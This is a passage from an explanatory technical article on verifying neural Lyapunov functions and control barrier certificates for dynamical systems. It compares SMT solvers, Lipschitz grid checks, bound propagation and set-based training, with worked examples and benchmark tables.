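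SEEV took 3.3 seconds to check a barrier with two layers of 512 units for a system with two state variables. The 2023 method took 631 seconds, and the SMT solvers dReal and Z3 had not finished after three hours. On an eight-variable system, SEEV checked a barrier with four layers of 16 units in 22.4 seconds, while the other three methods took more than three hours.

Ren and colleagues simplified the conditions for a system whose controller is already fixed, so that dx/dt = f(x) with f continuous. The safe set is forward invariant if and only if w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state of every piece that contains more than a corner or edge of the boundary. These states include those where a piece meets its neighbors, so the condition also covers the kinks. If ten pieces meet at one point, the 2023 conditions may require checking 1,023 combinations of pieces, while the newer condition requires at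 most ten checks.

Because the condition is necessary and sufficient, a single violation proves that the barrier is false. Ren and colleagues first use an optimiser to look for a boundary state where w·f(x) is negative. If it finds none, they use dReal to try to prove that none exists. The method also has to find the whole boundary, which it can do from one starting piece only if the boundary is connected.

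They tested 24 barriers on four systems with two to six state variables. The method verified 17 and proved the other seven false. The 2023 method verified five, all for the two-variable system, and reached no conclusion on the rest, in several cases because it ran out of memory. It cannot prove a barrier false.

The running times rose steeply with dimension. A barrier with two layers of 96 units took 774 seconds for the two-variable system, while one with two layers of 12 units took 31,113 seconds, more than eight hours, for the six-variable system. The eight-variable result from SEEV shows that dimension is not always prohibitive, but SEEV's training was designed to keep the number of pieces low.

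### What if the model is wrong?

All of these checks assume that the equations of motion are correct. Dai and colleagues, for example, represent the dynamics with a neural network, so their proof holds for that network, and it applies to the real robot only to the extent that the network matches the robot's dynamics.

A margin in the inequality can cover a bounded model error. Suppose the model's dx/dt is wrong by at most e at every state, and the gradient of V is never longer than M. The true dV/dt can then exceed the model's by at most Me, so the solver only has to prove that the model's dV/dt stays below −Me. This fails again near the target, because the available margin goes to zero. For the model dx/dt = −x with V = x² and e = 0.01, the true dV/dt could be as high as −2x² + 0.02|x|, which is guaranteed negative only for |x| > 0.01. An error that doesn't vanish at the target therefore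 forces the proof to exclude a ball around the target, even if the check on the model excluded none.

The size of e is hardest to establish when the model is learned from data. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used dReal to confirm the Lyapunov conditions for a learned controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, Quartz, De Sterck and Liu (2022) trained one network to predict unknown dynamics and another to serve as V, then checked the conditions with an SMT solver. To apply the result to the real system, they need a bound on the prediction error at every state, but they can measure the error only at the data points.

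A Lipschitz constant L for the error, which limits how much the error can change per unit of distance, gives the missing bound. If every state lies within distance d of a data point, the error is at most the largest measured error plus Ld. With a largest measured error of 0.001, L = 5 and d = 0.01, the bound is 0.051, of which 0.05 comes from the gaps between data points. L depends on the unknown dynamics, so the engineer has to know or assume a limit on how sharply the real system can change.

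## How can bounds cover the states between samples?

A Lipschitz constant can bound a model's error between data points, and it can do the same for a certificate inequality between grid points. Suppose the violation c changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state in the region lies within distance τ of a grid point. For a state x whose nearest grid point is xⱼ,

c(x) ≤ c(xⱼ) + L‖x − xⱼ‖ ≤ c(xⱼ) + Lτ.

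If c(xⱼ) ≤ −Lτ at every grid point, then c(x) ≤ 0 at every state, so a finite number of evaluations proves the inequality for infinitely many states.

In the scalar example with the narrow bump at x = 0.9, the samples were 0.2 apart, so τ = 0.1. Just to the right of the bump's peak, dV/dt changes by about 50 per unit of distance. With L = 50, V would have to decrease at a rate of at least 5 at every sample, but at x = 0.8 the rate is only 1.24, so the candidate correctly fails the check.

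This works only if L is a true upper bound. The steepest change between neighbouring samples in the example is about 6 per unit. An engineer who used that value as L would require a margin of only 0.6 and wrongly certify the states around the bump.

The check can also fail for a valid candidate. If the bump were a fifth as high, V = x² would decrease at every state except the target, and L would be about 13. With samples every 0.1, the required margin is 0.65. The rate of decrease is 1.08 at x = 0.9 and 0.72 at x = 0.6, but only 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the proof covers only states with |x| ≥ 0.55.

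Using a separate constant for each cell extends the proof to |x| ≥ 0.15 on the same grid. For example, between 0.45 and 0.55, dV/dt changes by at most 2.2 per unit of x, so a margin of 0.11 is enough. Closer to the target, the margin shrinks toward zero, as it did for the solvers, so no fixed cell size is small enough.

### The number of cells

Suppose the inequality holds with a margin of 0.1 everywhere on [−1, 1]ⁿ, and L = 5 when distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. Then τ can be 0.02, and each cell is 0.04 wide. That makes 50 cells per axis:

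| State variables | Cells | Time at a billion cells per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 16 seconds |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 7,700 years |

If L = 5 referred to straight-line distance, the twelve-variable problem would need about three million times as many cells, because a cell's corners are √12 times as far from its centre as its faces are.

A loose constant is expensive for the same reason. Doubling L multiplies the number of cells by 64 in six dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve. Yet the easy ways of computing L are usually loose. For a Lyapunov function, one valid constant for dV/dt is

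(largest curvature of V) × (largest speed) + (largest slope of V) × (largest rate of change of the dynamics).

For the original scalar example on −1.6 ≤ x ≤ 1.6, this gives 2 × 1.6 + 3.2 × 26.7, or about 89 instead of 50. The estimate combines the slope of V at the edge of the interval with the sharp change in the dynamics near the bump, although no single state has both.

An adaptive grid avoids some of this computation by starting with large cells and splitting only those where the bound is inconclusive. Where the margin is 1 instead of 0.1, cells can be ten times as wide, so covering the same region in six dimensions takes a millionth as many.

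### Networks with a built-in constant

In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) choose the network's Lipschitz constant before training. They construct each hidden layer so that its outputs for any two inputs are never farther apart than the inputs themselves, then scale the network to reach the chosen constant. Fixing the constant loses little generality in principle on a bounded region, because a Lyapunov function multiplied by a positive number is still a Lyapunov function.

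For the same reason, a small constant gains nothing by itself. Dividing V by ten divides L by ten, but also the rate of decrease, so the required number of cells stays the same. The benefit is that the construction also gives manageable bounds on the network's second and third derivatives. If H bounds the second derivative of a smooth violation c, then on a cell with midpoint m and half-widths vᵢ,

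c(x) ≤ c(m) + Σᵢ |∂c/∂xᵢ(m)|vᵢ + ½H‖v‖².

The first two terms use the actual value and slope at the midpoint. Only the last term relies on a worst-case constant, and that term falls to a quarter of its size when the cell's width halves. To find the worst value of c to within δ, the plain Lipschitz bound may need on the order of (1/δ)ⁿ cells, while this bound needs on the order of (1/δ)^(n/2). The controllers in the study use ReLU units, which have no second derivative at their kinks, so Wei and colleagues bound the controller's part of dV/dt with a Lipschitz constant and expand the rest.

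For a cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, the check that V decreases had not finished after four hours with the plain bound, but took 13 seconds with the higher-order bounds. For the pendulum, which has only two state variables, the plain bound was faster, at 0.17 seconds against 0.71.

The next table compares the higher-order method with dReal, the SMT solver from the previous section. In each case V has one hidden layer of 128 tanh units, and both methods check whether V decreases outside a small ball around the target.

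| System | State variables | dReal | Higher-order bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | about 989 s in the two of four trials that finished | 0.71 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | over 4 h | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 h | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

The higher-order method ran on a graphics card, which evaluates many cells at once, while dReal uses only the processor. When run on the processor, the higher-order method still checked the pendulum in 0.79 seconds, but it took more than 12 hours to check the robot arm.

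These proofs also allow bounded disturbances, such as wind on the quadrotor, which is one reason for excluding a ball around the target. They have a small gap, though, because the algorithm may report success once its upper and lower bounds on the worst case are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, even if the lower bound is slightly on the wrong side of zero. For the robot arm, the required rate of decrease near the excluded ball is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so a run that ended this way would not rule out a very slow rise in V. A run that ends because every cell passes does rule it out.

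### Bound propagation

A Lipschitz constant summarizes a network in one number, whereas bound propagation uses the network's weights at each layer to compute separate bounds for each cell.

The first step encloses each activation between two straight lines. For 0 ≤ z ≤ 1, tanh z lies above 0.762z, the chord between its endpoints, and below 0.786z + 0.069, its tangent at z = 0.5. Suppose the next layer computes z − tanh z. Substituting the lines gives

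0.214z − 0.069 ≤ z − tanh z ≤ 0.238z,

so the result lies between −0.07 and 0.24. The true range is 0 to 0.24. Simple interval arithmetic treats z and tanh z as unrelated and gives −0.76 to 1, which is far too wide.

Repeating the substitution through all the layers produces two linear functions of the state that enclose the network's output over the whole cell. A linear function takes its largest and smallest values at the corners of a cell, so these values are easy to find.

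A certificate also needs bounds on its gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of weight matrices and activation slopes, and the rate of change of V or h multiplies it by the dynamics. Products of two varying quantities are not linear, so the method replaces them with McCormick inequalities. If a is at most a₂ and b is at least b₁, then (a₂ − a)(b − b₁) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

ab ≤ a₂b + ab₁ − a₂b₁.

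In the scalar example, the bump is practically zero in the cell from 0.4 to 0.6. There, the gradient a = 2x is at most 1.2, and the dynamics b = −x are at least −0.6. The inequality gives dV/dt ≤ −2.4x + 0.72, which is at most −0.24, so V decreases throughout the cell. The true maximum of dV/dt is −0.32. The Lipschitz check with L = 50 would fail on this cell, because it requires dV/dt ≤ −5 at the midpoint, where dV/dt is −0.5.

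Like dReal, the method splits any cell it cannot settle. For this product, halving the cell cuts the error from 0.08 to 0.02. A complete proof needs cells that cover the region without gaps, which Bhave and Khound's random boxes do not do.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that checks barrier functions with tanh and other activations cell by cell. It encloses the dynamics with a linear approximation plus a bound on its error. Since each control has fixed limits and enters the inequality linearly, its best value is always at one of those limits. The cells are triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and the algorithm splits undecided cells along their longest edge. The method can also return counterexamples for a learner-verifier loop.

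They compared the method with dReal on identical networks. Each row below is one benchmark.

| Units per hidden layer | Cells examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | none given |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | none given |

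Bound propagation certified all six barriers. It was more than 300 times faster than dReal in the two cases dReal finished, though part of the speedup again comes from using a graphics card, a modest one with 6 GB of memory.

The number of cells depends heavily on the problem. Among the four networks with two layers of 64 units, one needed about 2,000 times as many cells as another. The largest network needed fewer than 10,000. Vertovec and colleagues found that most splitting happens where h or the margin in the barrier inequality is close to zero, because even a small error in the bounds can change the answer there. A designer can therefore reduce the number of cells needed to verify a barrier by training it with a larger margin, if the system allows it.

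### Where proof gives way to testing

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers and Lyapunov functions for systems with up to twelve state variables. Because proof became too expensive for the larger systems, they used three kinds of check:

- A formal proof covers every state in the region, using an extended version of α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation and splitting.
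- An empirical attack starts from many states and follows the gradient of the violation in search of a counterexample. If it finds none, one may still exist.
- A trajectory test simulates the system from random starting states and checks that it reaches the target. It does not check the Lyapunov inequality at all.

One experiment omitted the last stage of training, in which the network learns from counterexamples. On the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor, every run passed the trajectory test but failed the attack, so the controllers appeared to work even though their Lyapunov functions did not prove it.

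With the full training, Li and colleagues proved the conditions for each of the six problems with two state variables in about four seconds or less. dReal needed between 114 seconds and 11 hours. The four-variable cart-pole took 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer for it.

That is far longer than the 13 seconds in Wei and colleagues' cart-pole check, but the certified region is also much larger, with a volume of about 306 compared with roughly 0.5. A verification time is hard to interpret without the size of the region it covers. Even with both figures, the comparison is rough, because the two groups used different networks and controllers, and their models may differ too.

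For the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables, Li and colleagues could prove only that trajectories starting in the set V ≤ 0.2 stay there. They checked that V decreases in the thin band between V = 0.2 and V = 0.20001, which trajectories would have to cross to escape. Even this check took 58 hours, and it does not prove that the quadrotor reaches its target, since V could rise elsewhere inside the set. Their other six-variable systems passed only the attack and the trajectory test.

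For a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve state variables, the attack often still found counterexamples after long training, although more than a million simulated trajectories from the proposed region all converged. The simulations are good evidence for the controller under the simulated conditions, but the counterexamples show that V was not a valid certificate for the region.

Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the many products in the gradient condition, which linear functions bound poorly over large cells. Smaller cells tighten the bounds, but the number of cells grows with dimension, as in the Lipschitz check.

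### Training on sets instead of points

All of these methods first train a candidate and then check it. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, put the bounds into the loss itself. Their method applies to systems whose controller is already fixed. With h ≥ 0 as the safe side, the conditions are:

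- h < 0 on the whole unsafe set;
- h ≥ 0 on the whole set of possible starting states;
- dh/dt > 0 wherever h = 0.

At each training step, the method computes bounds on h over the first two sets. It then covers the boundary h = 0 with smaller sets and bounds dh/dt over each. It recomputes this covering at every step because the boundary moves as the weights change. The loss adds up the amounts by which the worst bounds violate the conditions, with a small margin for the strict inequalities.

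For example, suppose dx/dt = −x, with starting states from 0 to 1 and unsafe states from 2 to 3. The candidate h = 2.5 − x reaches 0.5 on the unsafe set, so the loss is positive and training lowers the constant. Once the constant reaches 1.5, h is at most −0.5 on the unsafe set and at least 0.5 on the starting set. At the boundary, x = 1.5, dh/dt is 1.5, which is positive, so the loss is zero and the barrier is proved.

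Unlike zero loss on samples, zero loss on these bounds proves the certificate valid without separate verification, because each bound covers every state in its set.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested set-based training on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, using ten random initialisations for each. Every run produced a valid barrier, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. On a linear system with eight variables, FOSSIL, a tool that uses the learner-verifier loop, succeeded in 80% of runs and took 48 seconds on average, while set-based training took one second. But on a two-variable system with an exponential term, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.

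The nine-dimensional result is less impressive than it sounds because the network for every system with four or more variables was a single linear layer, which made the boundary h = 0 flat. A flat boundary is easy to cover, and for most of these systems the method split the covering sets along only two dimensions. The largest network in the main tests, for a system with only two state variables, had two hidden layers of five units.

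The perfect success rate also depended on choosing the network and the covering separately for each system. On a linear system with four variables, the single linear layer always worked. Networks with one hidden layer succeeded in 40% to 90% of runs, depending on the covering, and networks with two succeeded in 30% to 50%. On the exponential system, the linear layer never worked, and the network with two hidden layers succeeded in 0% to 90% of runs. When training fails, it is impossible to tell from the loss alone whether the barrier is false or the bounds are too loose.
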